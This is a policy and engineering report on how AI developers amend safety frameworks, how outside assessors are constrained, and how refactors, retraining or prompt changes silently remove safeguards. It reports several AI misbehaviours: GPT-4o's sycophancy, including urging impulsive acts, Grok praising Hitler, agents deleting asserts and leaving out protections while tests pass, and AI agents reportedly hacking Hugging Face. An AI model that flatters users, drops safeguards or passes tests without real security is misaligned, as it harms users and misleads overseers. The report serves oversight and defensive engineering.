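Raising the threshold from four votes to five removes about two-thirds of the harmful changes and few of the good ones. Requiring unanimity would block most sensible updates. Real directors influence one another, so these figures probably overstate how much the choice of threshold matters.

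AI developers have good reason to worry about outdated rules. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its dangerous-capability tests in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. If nobody can update an unworkable rule, staff may exempt individual releases from it. A board can avoid part of the problem by requiring four votes to tighten a rule and five or more to loosen one, although people will sometimes disagree about whether an amendment tightens or loosens a rule.

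### How Anthropic amends its policy

Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, propose changes to it. The board of directors approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the company's directors and have no financial stake in it. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log the differences, but there is no waiting period.

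The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy and approves decisions to develop or deploy models. One person can therefore interpret a rule, apply it and propose its replacement. Separation of duties is meant to prevent this kind of concentration of authority, and here the board's vote is the check on it.

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy three times in the policy's first 29 months, then five times between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The biggest revision was version 3.0, in February. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk below acceptable levels. Duffy and Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* that version 3.0 removed the requirement to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability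 to control it.

Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. Developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It had also hoped its original policy would lead competitors to adopt similar ones, but suggested that this hadn't worked. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

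The case against the change is that a promise to pause matters most when rivals are moving ahead, since a company with no competition gives up little by waiting. Anthropic withdrew the promise as competitive pressure grew. According to Semafor, a board member contrasted the new, more flexible approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase comes from the story of Odysseus, who told his crew to ignore him if he asked them to untie him. Anthropic's board had no one in the crew's position to hold it to the promise, so it could withdraw the promise whenever it chose.

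In the same week as the new policy, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to end a $200 million contract unless Anthropic rolled back its safeguards. That dispute was about AI-controlled weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans, and Duffy and Eadicicco found no clear link between it and the policy.

Anthropic kept a narrower commitment to delay development or deployment in two cases. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed, but only while it believes its lead is significant. If all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can. It may pause in other circumstances but has not promised to.

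### What the trust can and cannot stop

Since Version 3.2, of April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of Anthropic's Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the trust's approval is also necessary when Anthropic's decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, meaning how much its model adds to the risk that other developers already create.

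These powers have the same weakness as the five-vote rule. Some decisions need the trust's approval, but the board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy that sets this requirement. Under the policy, the board could therefore remove the requirement and then take the decision alone. The trustees would have some leverage, because they choose some of the directors and the public would see the amendment. Still, requiring the trust's approval for any amendment that reduces its powers or loosens a safeguard would be safer.

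The policy's history shows why it is hard to distinguish correcting a rule from loosening it. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had completed a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months, because teams had been testing often at the expense of testing thoroughly. Anthropic had also not designed its evaluations in one area to establish a safety margin that the old policy specified, and the new version replaced that margin with a more general requirement. The company disclosed both lapses and judged the risk minimal. Its reasons for the changes are plausible, but if a company loosens each requirement it misses, it can become fully compliant without changing what it does.

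In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with its biology filters. That month it also amended a footnote to its ASL-3 security standard, which sets protections for models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons. Those protections no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision and argued that few employees could steal a model, whereas a way around the filters could reach many users. An outsider might accept that argument and still object to the word "minor", since the amendment excluded a whole group of possible thieves.

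Under version 3.4, Anthropic no longer has to share completely unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who have regular clearance, only with at least 200 employees. It must now also disclose, in general terms, when it has redacted the public version.

### How OpenAI amends its framework

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides with oversight from a board committee. Leadership also decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release, so the people who apply the rules can also change them.

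In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

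Writing these conditions down in advance is better than improvising them during a launch. But OpenAI judges whether it has met them, and the clause sets no absolute minimum. If a rival's filter misses 30% of dangerous requests, OpenAI's could miss 25% and still count as more protective. A third company with a similar clause could then cite OpenAI's filter to justify weakening its own. Anthropic also has commitments that depend on what competitors do, but they require it to match stronger safeguards and don't mention matching weaker ones.

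OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face. The staff who might have contributed most to the rewrite were leaving or moving. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* cites a Financial Times report that the company broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and made senior staff in other teams responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI described the cuts as streamlining before its stock market listing.

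David Robinson, who had led drafting of the current framework and overseen the safety reports on 12 major launches, later resigned. In a statement quoted by thezvi, he argued that the problem goes deeper than specific rules or new laws, and that AI companies need to talk about their culture. As far as he knew, in three and a half years he never met a colleague with experience making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

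The reorganisation doesn't show that the new framework will be weaker, and specialists placed in product teams may learn of risky changes sooner. The danger is that it is no longer anyone's main job to notice when a change to the cybersecurity rules, for example, undermines the biology rules.

### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since the start of 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

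SB 53 leaves the content of the rules largely to the company, and nobody outside the company has to approve an amendment. A developer can lower its own standard if it publicly explains why, and the explanation can come after the change. For example, a company could loosen a rule on the 1st of the month, release a model on the 10th and publish its reasons on the 30th.

The law also gives developers a reason to publish less, because they have to follow whatever they publish. A promise to "test models appropriately" is harder to check and harder to break than a promise to test every model against 400 known attacks.

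Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have to reassess their frameworks at least once a year. They must give each update a version number, a date, and an explanation of what changed and why. Within five business days of confirming an update, they give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises such models. The office doesn't approve updates in advance, but it can ask about passages withheld from the public.

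Illinois' SB 315 relies on audits, but an auditor who only checks a company's conduct against its current framework would pass a company that had dropped an inconvenient rule the day before the audit. To catch this, the auditor also has to review every amendment made since the previous audit and check which releases followed each one.

### The dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53. The company committed to assessing each new model in four categories: offensive cyber capability; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The model gets a tier from one to three in each category, and each tier has its own safeguards.

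In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had never assigned the tiers. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI assigned none for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said SB 53 lets companies choose their own rules, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through".

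OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices match legal requirements. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and given Astra the highest rating for cybersecurity.

This reply is stronger for some categories than for others. If OpenAI tested a model's cyber capability thoroughly under one framework, the missing tier in the other may just be missing paperwork. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so nothing could replace that tier. Loss of control was also the risk that the Hugging Face attack had made most obvious.

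The penalty depends on severity, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation. OpenAI could owe up to $3 million if each of the three releases counts as one violation, or up to $12 million if each missing tier counts separately. The total may also depend on whether the preview and the full release of GPT-5.6 count as one new model or two. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending the framework to remove the tiers and publishing a justification, which would have been somewhat embarrassing but would not have led to a fine.

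In February, Fortune had reported an earlier allegation by a watchdog that the release of GPT-5.3-Codex broke the same law. OpenAI denied that allegation too.

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He is suing for public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, so the case may not settle the question of the tiers. In the complaint, he accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", as Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

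Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI's leadership can amend the Preparedness Framework, but it couldn't amend a court order.

### Outside assessors

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman endorsed the idea of giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" to AI companies. About two weeks later OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US government and leading AI companies. One of its four commitments is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable.

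OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November. The table draws on the terms that thezvi quotes.

| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; restrictions on using what employees say |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase; narrower than METR's own proposal |
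| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the accord. They may well do so, but they fall short of what Altman endorsed. The assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and Apollo's team can't have a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list unless it brings OpenAI in. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale,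 told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism.

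OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo is more restricted in publishing what employees tell it. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a team raised a monitor's alarm threshold without approval, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but not that it was about a monitor.

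None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out. They would not cover the dispute over the risk tiers or an unannounced departure from the Preparedness Framework. Under Anthropic's policy, the company is to commission a third party about once a year to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures, though not whether the results were safe. Reviewers should notice a missing risk tier, but Anthropic's board could amend the commitment to hold these reviews.

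### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two days after signing the accord. The company said a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

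The researchers dispute this and say they don't believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch and two co-authors (2026), gives more of their account. Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the independent evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left accessible to her, and reported it within minutes. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

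Koch and his co-authors support AI whistleblowers and are not neutral. OpenAI has published no evidence that would let an outsider decide between the two accounts. An employer may have legitimate reasons to dismiss staff who mishandle secrets, including safety staff. But if Balesni's account is accurate, OpenAI penalised contact with the kind of organisation it had just agreed to work with.

Either way, the dismissals probably make the assessors' work harder. An employee who knows that a team has ignored a rule, or that an amendment was meant to get one model released, now has to guess how much it is safe to tell an assessor. All three researchers regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by stating in writing which disclosures to assessors it will never punish, and by letting someone outside management decide disputed cases. Anthropic's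 policy has a partial equivalent. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and at least one board member must receive any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer.

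## How can a refactor weaken a safeguard while every test passes?

A company can follow sound review rules and still approve a change that removes a safeguard if neither the author nor the reviewer notices the removal. This is especially likely in a refactor, because the author doesn't intend to change what the code does and the reviewer often relies on existing tests to confirm that its behavior hasn't changed.

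Most tests check that an action works, such as a customer paying or an agent deleting a file. If a refactor removes a safeguard, these actions still work, so the tests still pass. The next section covers how a retrained model can lose a refusal in a similar way.

### A delete function that loses its check

Suppose an AI agent helps to maintain a customer database. It may delete up to 100 rows on its own but needs a person's approval to delete more. Human staff don't need approval. The original function looks like this:

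```
delete_rows(user, rows, approval):
    if user is an agent and count(rows) > 100 and approval is missing:
        refuse
    remove rows from the database
```

Large deletions slow the database down, so an engineer rewrites the function to handle them in batches of 50. The engineer also moves the approval check into a helper that other functions can use.

```
check_approval(user, rows, approval):
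    if user is an agent and count(rows) > 100 and approval is missing:
        refuse

delete_rows(user, rows, approval):
    if count(rows) > 100:
        delete_in_batches(rows)
    else:
        check_approval(user, rows, approval)
        remove rows from the database

delete_in_batches(rows):
    for each batch of 50 rows:
        remove batch from the database
```

The new batch path never calls the helper, so the agent can empty the whole table without approval. The helper now runs only for deletions of 100 rows or fewer, which never need approval, so it can't block anything.

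The company has tests for the first three cases in the table but not for the fourth.

| Case | Before the refactor | After the refactor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes 20 rows | Deleted | Deleted |
| Agent deletes 500 rows with approval | Deleted | Deleted |
| Human deletes 500 rows | Deleted | Deleted |
| Agent deletes 500 rows without approval | Refused | Deleted |

A reviewer could easily miss the problem too, because the condition is still in the code, word for word, and the main function still calls the helper that contains it. Even a reviewer who noticed the missing call might suggest adding it in the wrong place. If the batch loop called the helper once per batch, the helper would count 50 rows each time and let every batch through.

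The rule depends on three yes-or-no facts: whether the user is an agent, whether there are more than 100 rows, and whether someone has given approval. That makes eight combinations, and the original code refuses only one of them. A tester who tried three of the eight at random would have a 62.5% chance of missing the refused one. With a fourth condition and still only one refused combination, three random tests would miss it 81% of the time. Testers who start from what users need to do are even less likely to try the refused combination.

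### Other ways to lose a refusal

A refactor can make a safeguard fail open instead of closed by changing how the code handles a missing result. Suppose the old code blocks a message unless the classifier's result is "safe", and the new code blocks it only if the result is "unsafe". Both versions behave the same when the classifier returns either result, so tests that supply only those two results still pass. But if the classifier times out and returns nothing, the old code blocks the message and the new code lets it through.

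A refactor can weaken a safeguard by changing a default setting. The code may look up whether approval is required for a system and use a default if it finds no entry. Someone tidying the settings may then change that default from yes to no. Systems with an explicit entry behave as before, so if the test system has one, the tests pass even though systems without an entry no longer require approval.

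An error handler can stop a refusal from taking effect. Many programs signal a refusal as they would a fault, by raising an error that stops the current task. Suppose a nightly job runs an approval check immediately before deleting data. The job keeps crashing on damaged rows, so an engineer adds code that catches every error, logs it and carries on. That code also catches a refusal from the approval check, so the job deletes the data even though the log records that the deletion was refused.

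Sometimes the tests hide the weakened safeguard. Real approval might need a person to click a button, so the tests replace the approval check with a stand-in that always returns approval. The tests then run quickly, but they would also pass if the real check were broken. A stand-in does little harm as long as at least one other test runs the real check and confirms that it blocks unapproved requests.

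Engineers also delete checks that look redundant. Suppose a company's web page and the code behind it both enforce a spending limit. The check in the code never seems to stop anything, because the web page has already rejected every order over the limit. But an agent that calls the code directly bypasses the web page, so the check in the code is the only one that limits its spending.

### Debian's predictable keys

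A clean-up in 2006 weakened the encryption keys of many computers running Debian, an operating system based on Linux. Debian ships its own version of OpenSSL, a library many programs use for encryption. Someone tidying that version removed code that a memory-checking tool had flagged. The code had supplied most of the unpredictable data for OpenSSL's random number generator, and without it an attacker could guess the keys.

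Debian uploaded the first faulty version of its openssl package on 17 September 2006, according to the security advisory *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008). The flaw stayed hidden for almost 20 months, until Luciano Bello discovered it and the advisory came out on 13 May 2008.

During that time OpenSSL kept producing keys that encrypted messages and let their owners log in. A test that made one key and used it would have passed, because the fault was visible only across many keys. If a faulty generator could produce only 30,000 different keys, each might look random, but a test that made 500 would have about a 98% chance of producing the same key twice.

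Upgrading fixed the generator but not the keys it had already made. Debian strongly recommended recreating every key that the faulty versions had generated, including those for remote login, private networks and website certificates. Each signature made with a DSA key relies on a secret random number, so Weimer advised users to treat any DSA key as compromised if they had ever used it for signing or authentication on an affected system, even if they had created it elsewhere. Computers that had never run Debian were also at risk if someone had copied a weak key onto them.

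An AI company that restores a lost safeguard similarly has to review what happened while it was missing. In the delete example, putting the approval check back would not recover any rows, and someone would have to go through everything the agent had deleted without approval.

### The fix that OpenSSH lost

Many administrators use OpenSSH to log in to remote computers. By default, its server disconnects anyone who hasn't logged in within two minutes. An alarm interrupts whatever the server is doing, and a short routine closes the connection. In 2006 Mark Dowd reported that this routine could corrupt the server's memory. It called other functions, such as those that write log messages, which were unsafe to run if the alarm had interrupted related work halfway through.

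The developers fixed this with a condition around the logging code, which made the routine exit unless logging was known to be safe at that point. *regreSSHion* (2024), by the security company Qualys, explains that a rewrite of the logging code accidentally removed the condition in October 2020. The flaw, now called CVE-2024-6387, returned and stayed hidden for about three years and eight months, until Qualys published its findings on 1 July 2024. It allowed an attacker without a password to take full control of certain Linux servers.

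An ordinary test would have been very unlikely to reveal the flaw. A test that let a single login expire would have shown a normal disconnection. In Qualys' experiments on 32-bit virtual machines, a carefully timed attack needed about 10,000 attempts on average to interrupt the server at the right moment, which takes a little over three hours at 100 connections every two minutes. On OpenBSD, another operating system, even the attack would have failed, because that system's logging function is safer to call from such a routine. A test of the safeguard itself, checking that the routine exited without logging on the affected systems, could have failed on the day of the rewrite.

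Removing the condition was a small part of a large logging rewrite and caused no visible problem. Carelessness is a poor explanation for the mistake, since Qualys calls OpenSSH one of the most secure programs in the world.

Until someone found the flaw, people who kept their software up to date were worse off than some who didn't. OpenSSH versions from 4.4p1 to just before 8.5p1 had the fix, and versions from 8.5p1 to just before 9.8p1 lacked it. Debian's *CVE-2024-6387* lists its older "bullseye" release as unaffected because the vulnerable code came later. According to Qualys' *Remote Unauthenticated Code Execution Vulnerability in OpenSSH Server (regreSSHion)* (2024), 31% of its customers' internet-facing OpenSSH servers were vulnerable.

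T, the number of days until someone notices a fault, was about 600 for Debian and 1,350 for OpenSSH, far higher than in the earlier examples of what a review is worth. With the other illustrative figures unchanged, a review that catches half of all faults would be worth $6,000 for the first change and $13,500 for the second. But a reviewer who doesn't know why a line is there may be unlikely to see that it must stay. If the review catches only one fault in twenty, those values fall to $600 and $1,350.

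### What four studies of AI-written code measured

AI agents now write refactors too, and four studies give some idea of how AI-written code affects security. Only *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming, 2026) looked specifically at refactoring. It examined pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) studied repairs to code that sets up cloud services. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) asked agents to repair insecure programs or write secure versions of them. In *When Talk Isn't Code*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models write new network software.

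| Study | Month (2026) | Kind of change | Sample | How it judged security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almukhtar and colleagues | May | Refactoring | 438 pull requests by five coding agents; 2,528 Python files compared | A tool that flags risky code |
| Agyekum and Santos | August | Repair | 5,968 repair histories from two models | 30 automatic security checks |
| Bai and colleagues | September | Repair and secure rewriting | 1,030 attempts by seven agent systems, all using one model | Automatic screening, then review by a person |
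| Li and colleagues | October | New code | 641 programs from 15 models | Attacks on the running programs |

### Refactoring and restructuring

Almukhtar and colleagues ran Bandit, a tool that flags risky patterns in Python, on each file before and after the agent's change. The change added more security findings than it removed in 4.7% of the files, removed more than it added in 3.5%, and made no net difference in the rest. Most of the new findings were risky coding practices rather than serious vulnerabilities. Maintainers merged 73.5% of the pull requests, including 27 that introduced new security findings.

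The study's closer look at deleted warnings is more relevant to safeguards. In Python, an assert statement stops the program if a condition doesn't hold. Bandit warns against relying on asserts for safety because Python can skip them in an optimised mode. The researchers read 100 cases in which agents had removed especially many warnings, and found that the agents had deleted asserts 16 times and replaced them with a permanent check only four times.

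Either edit removes the warning, but deleting the assert also removes any protection it gave, so a team can't treat fewer warnings as proof of safer code. Some of the 16 may have been redundant. The ratio also doesn't show how often agents delete guards in general, because the researchers chose these cases for their large reductions in warnings.

Bandit looks for dangerous code, so it would not have flagged the refactored delete function, which only left out a call. The 4.7% therefore doesn't measure how often AI refactors lose a safeguard, and the real share could be higher or lower. The sample may also include changes that were more than refactors, because an AI model classified the pull requests by their titles and descriptions.

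Agyekum and Santos came closer to measuring lost safeguards. They used 458 tasks that asked for Terraform code, which describes the servers, storage and permissions a company wants from a cloud provider. A model wrote the code, then tried up to five times to fix the errors that automatic tools reported. They counted a regression when a security check passed before a repair and failed after it. At least one regression occurred in 13.8% of the repair histories by an inclusive count, and in 3.3% by a strict one.

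Agyekum and Santos attribute most of the gap between these figures to how the checks handle code with several parts. If a repair leaves one of two encrypted storage areas unencrypted, the inclusive count records a regression, but the strict count doesn't because the encryption check still passes for the other area. They defend 3.3% as the conservative figure but advise operators to act on the inclusive count.

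For AI safeguards, it is also safer to track the inclusive count, because a single unprotected route can be enough to defeat one. A strict count would have excluded the contractor gap in Anthropic's biology filters, because the filters kept working on other traffic.

In 79% of the repairs with a regression, the model had restructured the code, for example by adding or removing whole blocks. These repairs changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for the others. This suggests that a model is more likely to lose a safeguard when it rewrites much more than the repair requires. However, an automatic classifier assigned the causes, and nobody checked its labels against human judgement. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may restructure less.

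About 37% of the lost checks passed again after a later repair. The security tool helped the models recover them by running after every repair and reporting what was failing. An agent that refactors code without such a tool gets no prompt to restore a lost safeguard. Earlier studies of this kind of repair could not show these losses because they reported only the score of the best version so far, which can never fall.

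### Repairs and new programs that pass their tests

Bai and colleagues looked for "silent failures", changes that pass the available functional checks but leave or create a security weakness. They gave 150 tasks to seven agent systems, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Automatic screening flagged 252 of the 1,030 valid attempts as possible silent failures, and manual review confirmed 170.

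| What went wrong | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent left out a protection that the task required | 82 | 48.2% |
| The agent introduced a new weakness | 52 | 30.6% |
| The agent added a protection that was too weak | 36 | 21.2% |

The researchers chose later tasks to find more examples of particular failures, so the 170 cases don't amount to a failure rate of 17%. Most of the cases also don't resemble a refactor that loses a safeguard. In the largest group, the protection had usually been missing from the start. The 52 new weaknesses are more similar to such a refactor, although many were in extra files the agents had created, such as configuration files.

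One of the tasks was to fix a program that built a system command from user text, which lets an attacker insert their own commands. The agent limited the length of the text and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The tests passed because they used only harmless text. Someone skimming the change might have mistaken the new length limit for the fix.

Li and colleagues distinguished working code from secure code more clearly, because they attacked the finished programs. In two of their three main settings, the models received five to eight public tests for each type of program, none of which contained an attack. Every program written in those settings passed its public tests, but some were still easy to attack.

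In the clearest example, a model called Kimi-2.6 wrote three programs to reassemble data that arrives in pieces. An attacker can send overlapping pieces that different systems assemble into different messages, so a safe program discards the whole message when pieces overlap. Kimi's instructions listed this rule, but its programs sorted and joined the pieces without checking for overlaps. All three passed every public test, but 22 of the 25 attacks with a clear result succeeded. When the model also received the full security requirements, two of 27 attacks succeeded.

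Models also left out protections that they evidently knew about. Programs that look up internet addresses can send each name in a random mix of capital and small letters and reject any reply that doesn't repeat the mix. When Li and colleagues asked 14 models which checks such a program needs, 13 named this one. The 14 models then wrote 42 programs from the full requirements. None of the programs included the check, because the requirements didn't mention it. After the researchers added a paragraph asking for it, the success rate of the attack it guards against fell from 100% to 34%.

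When the researchers also deleted the overlap rule from the requirements for reassembling data, the share of all attacks that succeeded rose from 2% to 6%. Part of the rise came from an attack that another rule still covered, though that part is based on small numbers.

This study measured new code, so the models had no existing safeguard to drop. Its results are still relevant to refactoring, because an agent may rewrite a module largely from its documentation and tests. If neither mentions a refusal, the agent may leave it out, even if it could explain why the refusal matters. A company can reduce this risk by writing each refusal into the requirements and reviewing edits to those requirements as changes to a safeguard.

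### When AI also writes the tests

A company with few tests may ask an AI model to write some before a refactor. In *AI-Assisted Unit Test Writing and Test-Driven Code Refactoring*, Smolić, Brčić and colleagues (2026) did this for a commercial web application of about 19,000 lines. Models wrote 382 test cases that recorded how the application behaved. A model then restructured the code and, with rare exceptions, could not edit the tests.

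Close to 40% of the unit tests the models wrote raised coverage, the share of code that the tests run, without usefully checking that code. The researchers found these tests by mutation testing, which a later section explains, and removed or changed them. Without that step, the high coverage figure would have greatly overstated how much protection the tests gave.

Tests that record existing behaviour are well suited to keeping it the same, but they also preserve existing faults, so someone still has to decide whether the behaviour was right. In this workflow, a test had to pass on the current code. If it failed, the models had a limited number of attempts to fix it before it was dropped. Suppose an earlier change had removed the approval check from the delete function. A test that correctly expected a refusal would fail and might be dropped. However, a developer inspected the failure logs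 after each round, which gave the team a chance to notice such a case.

### Whether AI loses more safeguards than people do

None of the four studies of AI-written code had people do the same tasks, so the studies can't show whether AI agents lose safeguards more often than human engineers do. Almukhtar and colleagues plan to compare AI refactors with human ones from the same projects and periods.

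People make these mistakes too. The Debian and OpenSSH changes both predate today's coding agents. Braz and colleagues, cited by Agyekum and Santos, studied 78 vulnerabilities at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. They found that bug fixes had introduced the vulnerabilities and that developers rarely discussed security while making the fixes. Smolić and colleagues cite research in which more than half of the code changes that introduced bugs also contained refactoring. It is hard to tell from that figure whether refactoring was to blame without knowing how many harmless changes also contain it.

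Even if AI agents are no more error-prone than people, they could remove more safeguards by accident because they make more changes. Suppose one refactor in 1,000 drops a safeguard. A team that merges 20 refactors a month would expect to lose one about every four years. If AI tools let the same team merge 500 a month, it would expect to lose one every two months.

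## How can a prompt change or retraining remove a safeguard unnoticed?

Code reviewers read a diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new versions, so they can find where a refactor dropped an approval check. Retraining can remove a safeguard without leaving a missing line to find. Even for a small model such as Llama-3.1-8B, a diff would list up to 8 billion changed numbers, with no labels to show which ones make the model refuse. A prompt edit produces a readable diff, but it shows only the changed wording, not how the model will respond to it.

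All of a model's behaviours come from the same numbers, so a change meant to improve one can alter others. Suppose a team retrains the purchasing agent to complete more orders without bothering staff. The agent may also become less likely to query an unfamiliar supplier, and the team will find out before release only if one of its tests includes such a supplier. Developers can test only the behaviours they think of, and only in a sample of situations.

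### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that this can raise safety concerns, including for mental health.

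OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one model. The April update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. It included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

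Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier the same week, says only that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Testing each change separately can miss this. Suppose an honest answer outscores a flattering one by 3 points, and each of three changes shifts the scores 1.25 points towards flattery. The honest answer still scores higher after any one or two of the changes, but after all three the flattering answer leads by 0.75 points.

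OpenAI also tested the combined model before release, and the results were mostly good. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, showed nothing alarming, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Its safety evaluations mainly tested for harm that a malicious user could do. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but this was weaker evidence than it appeared because training had rewarded the model partly for pleasing users, which is also what the trial measured.

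Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, staff had been discussing the problem in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related issues such as emotional reliance. But the release procedure did not yet incorporate that research.

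OpenAI noticed quickly, by Sunday 27 April, that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its review so that behaviour problems, such as deception or unreliability, can block a launch even if the only evidence is indirect or comes from testers' impressions. It also added tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let some users opt in to try certain updates early. It did not say how strong a tester's doubt must be to stop a release, so the new rule still depends heavily on who makes that judgement.

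OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. It later concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch", which is a good reason not to let a team exempt a retrained model from review by calling it minor.

### Grok's old instructions in July 2025

A prompt can also change when nobody has edited it. On the night of 7 July 2025, xAI updated code upstream of the Grok bot on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's statement that the update unexpectedly added a set of deprecated instructions. The bot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. Grok's two unreviewed prompt changes earlier that year, by contrast, were deliberate edits.

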